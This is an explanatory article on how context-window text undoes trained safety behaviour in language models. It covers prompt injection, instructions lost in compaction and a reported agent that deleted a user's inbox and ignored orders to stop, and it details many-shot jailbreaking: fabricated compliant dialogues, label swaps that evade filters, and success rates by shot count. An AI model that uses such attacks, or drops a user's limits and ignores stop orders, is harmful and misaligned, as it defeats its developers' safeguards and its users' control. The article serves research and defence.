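# Context windows as a source of alignment failures in language models

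## What a language model does with its context window

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the text in its context window, and some deliberate randomness. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The context window holds all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next word, up to a fixed maximum length. Developers build most of a model's safety behaviour into the weights by training it to decline certain requests, keep to the character of a helpful assistant, and give some sources of instruction more authority than others. The weights stay the same between conversations, but the text in the window keeps changing, and researchers have found several ways that text can undo the trained behaviour.

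These cases are alignment failures in the ordinary sense, because the system does something that the people who built or run it did not want. But they fit poorly with a long tradition of thinking about AI risk in which the danger comes from a machine with goals of its own.

### One stream of tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, units that usually correspond to a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, a model with weights θ computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next:

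P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so each new token becomes part of the context for the next. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability falls on "Paris". If a sentence before it says that the government in this story has moved to Lyon, much of the probability shifts to "Lyon", although the model's weights have not changed. This dependence of the output on the preceding text is called conditioning.

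A chat product shows messages in separate speech bubbles, but the model receives everything as one continuous stream. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that this stream includes the operator's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning. Only role tags divide it. They are short markers, also made of tokens, that label each stretch of text with its source. The paper uses five roles: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and tool output.

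OpenAI's published format for its open-weight gpt-oss models includes a complete example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The text begins with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date, followed by a message with the operator's instructions and a description of a weather function, and then the user's question. The model adds a line of reasoning that it needs the weather function, then a call to that function with the name of the city. The software runs the function and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the text under a tool tag. It then opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there with all the preceding text as its context.

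In OpenAI's format, the tags rank text by authority. System text outranks the operator's instructions, which outrank the user's messages, and tool output comes last. A command in a web page retrieved by a tool should therefore not override the user's wishes. But the tags are also just tokens, and a model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to. Ye and colleagues find that the authority a model gives a text depends largely on how the text sounds.

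The model itself keeps no record of the conversation between calls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory in its guide *Context windows*. At every turn, the model receives the earlier messages again, with the newest one at the end. The software can also edit this history. For example, Anthropic's service removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the text the model uses for its next answer may differ from the transcript a user would reconstruct.

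### How attention combines the context

To compute the next-token distribution, the model has to combine information from many positions in the stream. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, this is the job of attention. At the current position the network computes a score sᵢ for each token i in the context, which measures how relevant that token is there. It then turns the scores into weights:

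aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Each token also has a value vector vᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes what the token contributes. The attention step outputs the weighted average a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. The attention weights aᵢ are recomputed for every context, unlike the trained weights θ. They are all positive and sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

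A hypothetical example shows why length might matter. Suppose one token in an operator's rule has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the rule's token gets roughly 13% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.15% in a context of 100,000. Real models run many attention steps in parallel in each of dozens of layers. Some of those steps can learn to score a relevant token high enough to stand out in a very long text, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect called "context rot".

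### What post-training changes

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training, fits the weights to a huge body of text. After pretraining alone, a model given a question may answer it, or may continue with five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model acts as an assistant and refuses some requests. It usually combines supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely.

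A model post-trained with either method still computes a distribution over the next token given the context. Post-training changes which continuations are likely in a given context, so a bare request for something dangerous is now very likely to be followed by an opening such as "I can't help with that". How far this effect extends to contexts unlike those in training is an empirical question.

One way a context can differ from the examples that teach a model to refuse is in length. Those examples are probably mostly short, though this is an inference from their usual form and the resources they require. A harmful request and a polite refusal fit in a few hundred tokens, and an example hundreds of times longer takes more work to write and grade and more computing power to train on. Safety tests have also been short. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, note that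 earlier evaluations relied on short prompts, and that LongSafety, a benchmark for long inputs, used around 5,000 tokens. They suggest that training on short sequences might explain why the models they tested deteriorated so badly at 100,000 tokens, but they did not test that explanation.

### Learning from examples in the context

A model can also learn something new from its context. Suppose a user pastes in three labeled restaurant reviews. A complaint about cold soup is labeled "rain", praise for a waiter is labeled "sun", and a complaint about noise is labeled "rain". The user then adds a fourth review, which praises the bread, and leaves its label blank. A capable model will fill in "sun", even though nobody has explained the code. What it learned won't carry over to a new conversation, because its weights never changed.

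Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each worked example a shot. Much of a language model's usefulness comes from it, since a user can set up a task in a minute without any training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on six harmless benchmarks, including sets of trivia and commonsense questions, and found that the desired answers became steadily more probable as the number of shots increased. Shots can also show conduct that a developer has trained the model to avoid, and the number that an attacker can supply depends on the size of the window. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023, accepted only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many shots Anil and colleagues could try on it.

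### Longer windows and what fills them

That limit has mostly gone. Anil and colleagues date the main jump to 2023, when the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels or codebases. Commercial models have smaller windows, though many leading ones now accept about a million tokens. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 200,000 tokens for that model, released in November 2025, and 1 million for its successor, Claude Opus 5.

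| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 2,000 | Hadeliya and colleagues |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2023 | 4,096 | Anil and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 128,000 | Hadeliya and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 400,000 | Hadeliya and colleagues |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2025 | 2,000,000 | Hadeliya and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 200,000 | Anthropic |
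| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |

People rarely type anything close to a million tokens. Most of the text that fills a large context window comes from agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each result a tool returns goes into the window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short programming session with its agent Claude Code. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, 4,200 of them in the system prompt. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45 tokens, and reading one file adds another 2,400. By the time the agent reports that the bug is fixed, the window holds nearly 20,000 tokens, of which the user wrote about 0.2%. The token counts are illustrative, but the proportions help to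 explain why an agent's behaviour can depend so much on text that its user never wrote or read.

Longer jobs can generate more tokens than many models' context windows can hold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks on which a single run generates several hundred thousand tokens on average.

### Compaction

When the context window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95%, the software around an agent compacts the context. It has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is about 12% as long as the conversation it replaces. It keeps the user's requests, the important pieces of code, the errors and the pending tasks, and it drops the full tool outputs and the intermediate reasoning. OpenAI offers a version that replaces the old context with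 an encrypted item. People cannot read this item, so developers cannot directly check which instructions it still contains.

Compaction does lose some instructions. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it must not copy the original, it must not use the internet, and its implementation must be its own work. The rules appear only in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. The task scores of the models with million-token windows hardly depended on how early compaction began, because an agent can reread its own files to check its progress. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would therefore not detect the loss. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what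 to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which studies the same kind of instruction, proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them apart from the summary.

In a widely shared incident from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built on the program OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox. According to her account, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. It also kept going despite several orders to stop, which compaction does not obviously explain, since those orders were only minutes old.

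### Conditioning failures and goal failures

Cases like Yue's suggest a way to sort unwanted behaviour by its cause. A conditioning failure is unwanted behaviour that appears or disappears when the context changes but the weights stay fixed, and that can be explained without a persistent unwanted goal. A goal failure is unwanted behaviour explained by an objective that the system pursues across different contexts.

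In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after their context is compacted. Each session began with a rule, for instance that the agent may send email only to addresses inside the company. After a stretch of ordinary work, the agent received a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full history in view, but they did so in 30% of episodes after a single compaction. Chen also edited GLM-5.1's summaries by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back.

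A helpful assistant would send a document to a lawyer if nothing forbade it, so these violations can be explained without any intent to leak contracts. Models that had never received the rules took the forbidden actions in 47% of episodes. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, which were only in the context, but by only 6 points for norms that models already refuse to break because of their training, such as the one against disclosing a customer's social security number.

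The 30% figure is tentative. It comes from a single-author preprint with 27 episodes for each model in each condition, and the summaries had to fit a tight word limit. When Chen varied that limit, the violation rate fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word summaries, so the rate in a deployed product could be much lower. The difference between having a rule in the context and not having it is much better supported, and the argument for a conditioning failure depends only on that difference.

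In a goal failure, by contrast, an assistant might promote one company's products in travel advice, recipes and code, and switch to subtler hints when a user forbids recommendations. A single objective explains this behavior without a separate explanation for each context, and it also predicts what the assistant will do in untested contexts. Sensitivity to context does not by itself rule out a goal, because a system that misbehaves only when it detects no supervision is also sensitive to context. This is why the test has its second question and why some cases are hard to classify.

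Four kinds of failure look at first like conditioning failures. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the window with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, until the model does something it learned to refuse in post-training. In prompt injection, a model obeys text from a source with little authority, such as a web page, as if it came from the user or the operator. In persona drift, a model moves away from the character its developers intended as text accumulates over a long conversation. Finally, the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, can rise or fall steeply as the context grows, even when the added text is unrelated to the request.

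## Why examples in the context can outweigh training

Enough examples of unwanted behavior in the context can reverse the effects of post-training. The most developed explanation, which comes from probability theory, is that a language model is a mixture of many personas, the characters its answers might express, and the context is evidence about which persona is speaking. Post-training makes unwanted personas improbable but does not remove them, and each example of unwanted behavior makes them more probable again.

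### Where the mixture comes from

Pretraining text comes from many authors. Working out whether a lawyer or a teenager wrote an unfamiliar letter makes it easier to predict the next sentence, both for a person and for a network that learns to predict text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. If the training sequences come from many unlabeled sources, the predictor with the lowest average error is a weighted average of one predictor per source, where each weight is the probability of that source given the text so far.

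Genewein and colleagues' test case is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor gives heads a 50% chance before any flips, and a 25% chance after one head and five tails. A network that has learned to predict such sequences makes this adjustment from the flips in its context. Genewein and colleagues expect language models to approach this ideal as they improve, though they list reasons a real model may fall short, such as limited data, limited capacity and inputs unlike anything in training.

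### Adding up the evidence

Let U be an unwanted persona, W everything else the model might express, and x the text in the context. Bayes' rule gives the probability of U once the model has processed x:

P(U | x) = P(U) P(x | U) / [P(U) P(x | U) + P(W) P(x | W)]

The same rule gives P(W | x), with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves the odds:

P(U | x) / P(W | x) = [P(U) / P(W)] × [P(x | U) / P(x | W)]

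Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the unwanted persona is before the model has any context, and post-training lowers them. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the unwanted persona explains the text than the alternatives do.

Suppose that one persona in 1,000 is rude, and that it is ten times as likely as the others to give a rude reply. The odds of the rude persona start at 1 to 999. One rude reply in the context raises them to 10 to 999, a second to 100 to 999, and a third to 1,000 to 999, which is about even. After a fourth, the probability of the rude persona is 91%.

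Training fixes the prior before the conversation starts, but every new example adds evidence. If the evidence can grow without limit, it will eventually outweigh any fixed prior. This account doesn't require the model to have a persistent goal. If the rude replies are removed from the context, the odds return to 1 to 999, as expected in a conditioning failure.

### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a theorem. Roughly, if a model has a nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring that behaviour out, and a longer prompt can do so more reliably. The precise theorem requires more than a nonzero probability.

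It starts from a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, on some trait such as politeness. A model's score after a given prompt is the average over the sentences it might produce next. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- The model's distribution over texts is a mixture, P = qP₋ + (1 − q)P₊, in which the badly behaved component P₋ has a weight q greater than zero.
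- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, so its average score never rises above some negative level L.
- However much text from P₋ has gone before, P₋ and P₊ still differ in their predictions of the next sentence by more than a fixed amount d. This difference is the average log likelihood ratio that one more sentence from P₋ supplies.

Under these assumptions, for any small tolerance ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below L + ε. With natural logarithms, the number of sentences it needs is

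(1/d) × [log(1/q) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

In the proof, the prompt consists of sentences drawn from P₋. Each sentence adds more than d, on average, to the evidence for P₋, so at least one text of n sentences adds more than nd. Once the total evidence is well above log(1/q), nearly all of the mixture's weight is on P₋, and the model behaves like P₋.

The prompt's length grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds 13.8/d sentences, which is fewer than three if d is 5. For Llama models and traits such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate values of 18 to 30 for log(1/q) and 5 to 20 for d. With ε at 0.1, those ranges give prompts of about one to seven sentences. In an experiment with the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the fitted values put the turning point at about three sentences, close to where the model's answers changed.

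The same paper extends the theorem to some common safeguards. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to it. In the experiment, such a prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker who spreads the text over many turns needs more of it in total. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds only log n to the bracket in the formula.

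### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem requires a persistently bad component with a weight above zero, which is a stronger condition than bad behaviour merely being possible. Models compute next-token probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula as attention weights, so every text has a probability above zero. But a behaviour can be possible without a component that persistently produces it. For example, if a model inserted a rude sentence once in a million, at random and regardless of the context, no prompt could make rudeness more likely.

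It is hard to check whether real models contain such components, because nobody knows how to extract them. Wolf and colleagues used the ordinary chat model as a stand-in for P₊ and a copy fine-tuned on statements of an unwanted trait as a stand-in for P₋. They also found that a simple classifier could tell wanted from unwanted statements by the model's internal representations, with about 95% accuracy on average over 100 traits. This shows that the model represents the traits, but not that it is built from separate personas. The chat model kept resisting the bad statements when only line breaks separated them, but stopped resisting when chat-turn markers separated them. This may be because a string of unpleasant sentences is weak evidence about the assistant's character unless it looks like a conversation.

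The most demanding assumption is that the components stay distinguishable. A well-behaved component can also learn from its context, and after twenty rude replies it may predict the twenty-first almost as accurately as the rude component does. Each further reply then provides less evidence for the rude component. Wolf and colleagues show that the argument still holds if the difference between the components shrinks slowly, as d/nʰ with h below 1, where n is the number of sentences so far. The total evidence then grows without limit, roughly as n to the power 1 − h. If the difference shrank as d/n², however, the total would never exceed about 1.64d on average, and a low enough prior on the rude component could keep it from dominating after any amount of such text.

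Coin-flip experiments give some idea of how real models add up evidence, because the correct answer is known exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but the rule fitted them better when it gave older flips less weight. If that discount were constant, it would limit the total evidence. For example, if each flip counted for 90% of the one after it, even an endless series would weigh no more than ten fresh flips. It is unclear whether the same discount applies to long dialogues.

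Gupta and colleagues also found that, at least in this simple setting, examples affected the models' predictions more than instructions did. When they stated the coin's bias in a sentence, models without instruction training mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-trained models did better but still leaned towards heads. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them exact.

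The theorem also places no limit on prompt length. Real context windows are finite, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But they estimate that a few sentences could be enough to misalign one, which suggests that the cap would have to be very low.

The context is also limited in what it can bring out. According to Genewein and colleagues, a prompt can steer an ideal predictor to any single task that had some weight in pretraining, but may fail if the task requires substantially new behaviour or is itself a mixture. They trained small networks on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to sequences that came half the time from a coin with a bias of 0.2 and half the time from one with a bias of 0.8. Changing the weights achieved this, but no prompt did, because a long prompt makes the network settle on one coin. This limit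 gives little assurance about a large language model, because its pretraining text contains most kinds of bad conduct and it is hard to establish that any behaviour is really new to it.

### A worked example

The effect of slowly growing evidence is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the unwanted persona has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the evidence from N shots equals the square root of N. These values are illustrative and do not come from any model. The log odds are then

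log(1/999) + √N = −6.91 + √N

The log-odds reach zero, which means even odds, when √N is 6.91, at about 48 shots. If further training makes the persona ten times rarer, the log-odds start at −9.21 and reach zero at about 85 shots, so an attacker needs less than twice as many examples.

| Shots | Persona's probability, prior 1 in 1,000 | Persona's probability, prior 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
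| 4 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 48 | 51% | 9% |
| 85 | 91% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A short test could easily miss the problem, because the persona appears less than 1% of the time in either column with four examples in the context but is nearly certain in both with 256.

Window size matters for the same reason. If each example takes 200 tokens, Llama 2's 4,096-token window holds about 20 examples, enough to bring the probability of the first persona to 8%. A million-token window holds 5,000. To keep the odds below 1 to 1 in a window that large, training would have to lower the prior to about 1 in 5 × 10³⁰.

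Making each example less persuasive would help much more. If the evidence were half the square root of N, the first persona's odds would become even at about 191 shots instead of 48. So it matters a great deal whether post-training changes only the prior or also how fast the model learns from examples.

### Suppressed behaviours that return

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure those two effects separately. They derived a formula for how probable the next example becomes after n examples of the same kind. With two personas it reads

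[q·u^(Kn+1) + (1 − q)·w^(Kn+1)] / [q·u^(Kn) + (1 − q)·w^(Kn)]

Here q is the prior of the persona the examples come from, u is the probability this persona assigns to such an example, and w is the probability the rest of the model assigns to it. K measures how much the model learns from each example. With no examples, the formula gives the average of u and w, weighted by the priors. As the number of examples n grows, it approaches u, so a low prior delays the behaviour but does not change its final level.

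The researchers first fitted the formula to small transformers trained from scratch on strings of symbols, with five random processes each generating an equal share of the strings. They then fine-tuned the networks on strings from only one process, much as post-training favours one kind of assistant, and used examples in the context to bring back the other four. Small amounts of fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior of the other four processes but barely affected how well the networks modelled them. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed.

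Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, was an exception to this pattern. In these experiments, it changed more of what the networks had learned, but it also damaged the favoured process. So post-training can do more than change the prior.

Arora and colleagues also compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction training. The tests included three sets of personality questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaks. Instruction training lowered the estimated prior of the unsafe behaviours, but the behaviours returned when the context contained enough examples. The researchers suggest this may be because developers use far less computing power for instruction training than for pretraining.

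Wolf and colleagues found a hint that post-training may make the problem worse. Their estimate of d, the evidence in each bad sentence, was about five times as large for the chat version of Llama 2 13B as for the version without post-training. They conjecture that this is because rude text is stronger evidence about its source when the usual assistant is almost never rude. The estimate relies on the same stand-in components as their other estimates.

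The fitted priors are informative only to the extent that the formula describes what models really do. On seven instruction-trained models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, against 0.160 for a simple S-shaped curve and 0.168 for a power law, the form that Anil and colleagues had used. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used only the small synthetic networks. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian learners.

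### Steering and context as one sum

If log odds are the right quantity, changing the prior by some other means should add to the effect of the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing the model's internal state directly. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering takes the average activations for text that shows a trait, subtracts the average for text that does not, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

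The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for adopting the persona. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the context, then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to the next question.

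They describe the result with a single equation:

log odds = b + a·m + g·Nʳ

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect per unit of strength. N is the number of shots, g sets the size of their effect, and r is less than 1 because later shots add less. In the worked example, g is 1, r is one half and m is 0. Adding 2 to the log odds through steering would lower the break-even point from 48 shots to about 24, and subtracting 2 would raise it to about 79.

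The equation predicts an S-shaped curve, and the measured curves had this shape. The first examples barely change the probability, which then rises steeply around 50% and levels off near its maximum. Steering towards a persona moved the curves to the left, so fewer examples were enough, and steering away moved them to the right. Near 50%, a small change in either the context or the steering could switch the model's typical answer.

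To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted break-even points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. This is strong evidence that the two effects add up in log odds, but weaker evidence for the persona explanation, because any process in which two influences add up like this would produce the same curves. The researchers call the odds the model's "belief" in a persona, but they infer this belief from the model's answers.

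The held-out data also came from the same personas as the fitting data, so the test gives little evidence on whether the numbers for one persona would predict another. The other two models in the study were about as small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Yes/no questions make the odds easy to measure, but they leave out most of what a persona does in open conversation. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and very strong steering broke the pattern. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

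### The rival reading: context as temporary training

Other researchers describe in-context learning as a kind of training that takes place while the model reads. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, apply this idea to harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on N examples moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that makes the answers in those examples more probable:

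θ′ = θ − (η/N) × [∇L₁ + … + ∇L_N]

Each L is the negative log-likelihood of one answer, ∇L is the direction in the weights that increases it fastest, and η is the size of the step. In this reading, N harmful examples in the context change the model's activations approximately as such a step would, even though the weights don't change. The unwanted behaviour then comes from the equivalent of brief training on bad data, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden persona in the mixture.

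Chen and colleagues looked for this change inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the activations for one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples, and plotted them on a map made from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With one example, the request lay among the harmful ones, which the models refuse. It moved further with each increase, and with 16 examples it lay among the harmless ones.

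The movement is informative, but a steady gain in evidence for an unwanted persona could also produce it. The mathematics also shows less than the paper suggests. It derives how a small training step would change the activations, but relies on earlier theoretical work for the claim that a transformer performs something like that step. The formula also averages over the examples, so it does not explain why 16 examples move the request further than one unless the effective step grows with the number of examples.

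The two readings may both be right, since one describes what the model computes and the other how it might do so. They make different predictions about examples that call for new behaviour, because training can create such behaviour while a Bayesian mixture can only choose among sources it already contains. In the two-coin experiment by Genewein and colleagues, training succeeded where every prompt failed, which is evidence against treating context and fine-tuning as equivalent, at least in small networks. A stronger test would give a large model examples of a skill that was demonstrably absent from its pretraining data.

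Another test is to change the order of the examples. If the examples all come from one unchanging source, Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order, whereas a series of training steps usually gives the latest examples more influence. Gupta and colleagues found that older coin flips had less influence, which fits the training view. It also fits a Bayesian predictor that allows for a change of source, and the coin in that experiment did change.

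The most direct comparison would be to put a set of examples in the context of one copy of a model and fine-tune another copy on the same examples. If context works like training, the activations of the two copies should shift in the same direction, even for requests on unrelated topics. If context selects a persona, the copy with the examples in its context should also take on traits that the examples never showed but that appeared alongside the shown traits in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning can also produce traits that the examples never showed, so the test would have to compare which traits appear and how quickly.

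## Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to learn from examples to get around its post-training. After enough examples of compliance, a model often answers a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Removing the examples restores the refusal, which makes this the clearest of the conditioning failures.

Anil and colleagues published the main study of the attack in 2024 and held a meeting to warn other developers about it. The models they tested are long out of date, but later work on defences still starts from their measurements. Anil and colleagues also note that an apparently harmless product update, the longer context window, exposed the models to the attack.

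### The 2024 experiments

The attack needs hundreds of harmful answers, which Anil and colleagues generated with a model trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful requests. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and added the target question at the end. The model under attack had written none of this dialogue. The standard version requires API access, because products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert an invented history.

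Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and they covered three kinds of unwanted behaviour:

- answers to harmful requests in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods
- yes/no answers that express a malevolent personality, such as a psychopathic one
- insults in reply to ordinary questions, for instance about buying a guitar

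Claude 2.0 also judged whether each reply to a harmful request was a refusal. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
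| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues write that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is too strong for harmful requests, since the tabulated results stop at 205 shots with success rates between 39% and 73%. The word fits the other two tests better. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. In the personality test, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B almost always gave psychopathic answers after more than about 128 shots.

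The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate on harmful requests was still rising at that length, so the experiments did not establish an upper limit for the attack on these models.

A separate group within the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Many-shot prompts with 128 examples succeeded on Claude 2.0 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best of several other jailbreaks in HarmBench's own tests. The two figures come from different automated graders. Where the graders disagreed, the one used for the many-shot attack usually marked the attack as a failure, so the change of grader probably doesn't explain the gap.

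### Which examples work

An attacker may not have examples of the answers they want, such as dangerous technical knowledge. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other topics would work. The attack failed when they asked Claude 2.0 about deception after giving it examples only from the discrimination category. When the examples came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with deception examples. For most other target categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but success still rose with the number of examples.

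The evidence account from the previous section roughly predicts this. A hundred prejudiced answers are good evidence that the assistant is prejudiced, but poor evidence that it will help with fraud. When the examples cover many topics, the simplest explanation for all of them is an assistant that answers anything. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) expresses this as a formula. Each harmful example adds some evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour, but similar examples partly repeat each other, so a varied set provides more evidence than a similar set of the same size.

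The attack also worked when the dialogue was formatted differently. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes appeared to make the attack more effective, possibly because the new formats looked less like the conversations in safety training, but they did not substantially change how quickly its effect grew with more examples. In another test, the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words. Within the first few exchanges, the model's activations at those words came to resemble its activations at the real labels. A filter that searches for the usual labels would therefore miss some attacks.

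Many-shot prompts can also be combined with a second jailbreak. Adding a known trick that puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse raised the success rate at every prompt length. Adding a computer-optimised string of characters raised it a great deal when the prompt had no examples but much less when it had many.

### A power law for shots

When success rates are close to zero, as they are at 4 shots in the table, it is impossible to tell whether the examples had no effect or one too small to see. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, averaged over many questions. NLL falls as the answers become more likely, even when their probability rises only from one in a billion to one in a million, a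 change too small to detect with any practical number of sampled replies.

On every task, the NLL followed a curve of the form

NLL = C × n^(−a) + K

where n is the number of shots. The other terms have the following meanings:

- K is the level that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. It can be near zero for a yes/no answer. For a long answer it should be higher, because even a fully compliant model could word the answer in many other ways.
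- C is the height of the curve above K at one shot. It measures roughly how strongly the model resists before the examples have had much effect.
- a sets how fast the remaining gap closes. Each doubling of the shots multiplies the gap by 2^(−a), so with a at 0.25 every doubling removes about 16% of it.

When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − a log n. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line that starts at log C and falls with slope a, so researchers call C the intercept and a the slope. The formula fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. Anil and colleagues also tried a version that levels off for small n, C × (1 + n/m)^(−a) + K, where m is another fitted constant. It matched the first few shots better, though they acknowledge that the extra constant may be the reason.

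A numerical example shows why the difference between intercept and slope matters for defence. With illustrative values of a = 0.25, K = 0 and C = 2, the NLL of a harmful "yes" falls to 1, a probability of about 37%, at 16 shots. If more safety training raises C by half, to 3, the attack still works but needs 81 shots to reach the same probability. That is about five times as many, because n = (C/NLL)^(1/a) when K is 0, so multiplying C by 1.5 multiplies n by 1.5^4.

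| NLL reached | Probability of the harmful answer | Shots, C = 2, a = 0.25 | Shots, C = 3, a = 0.25 | Shots, C = 2, a = 0.125 |
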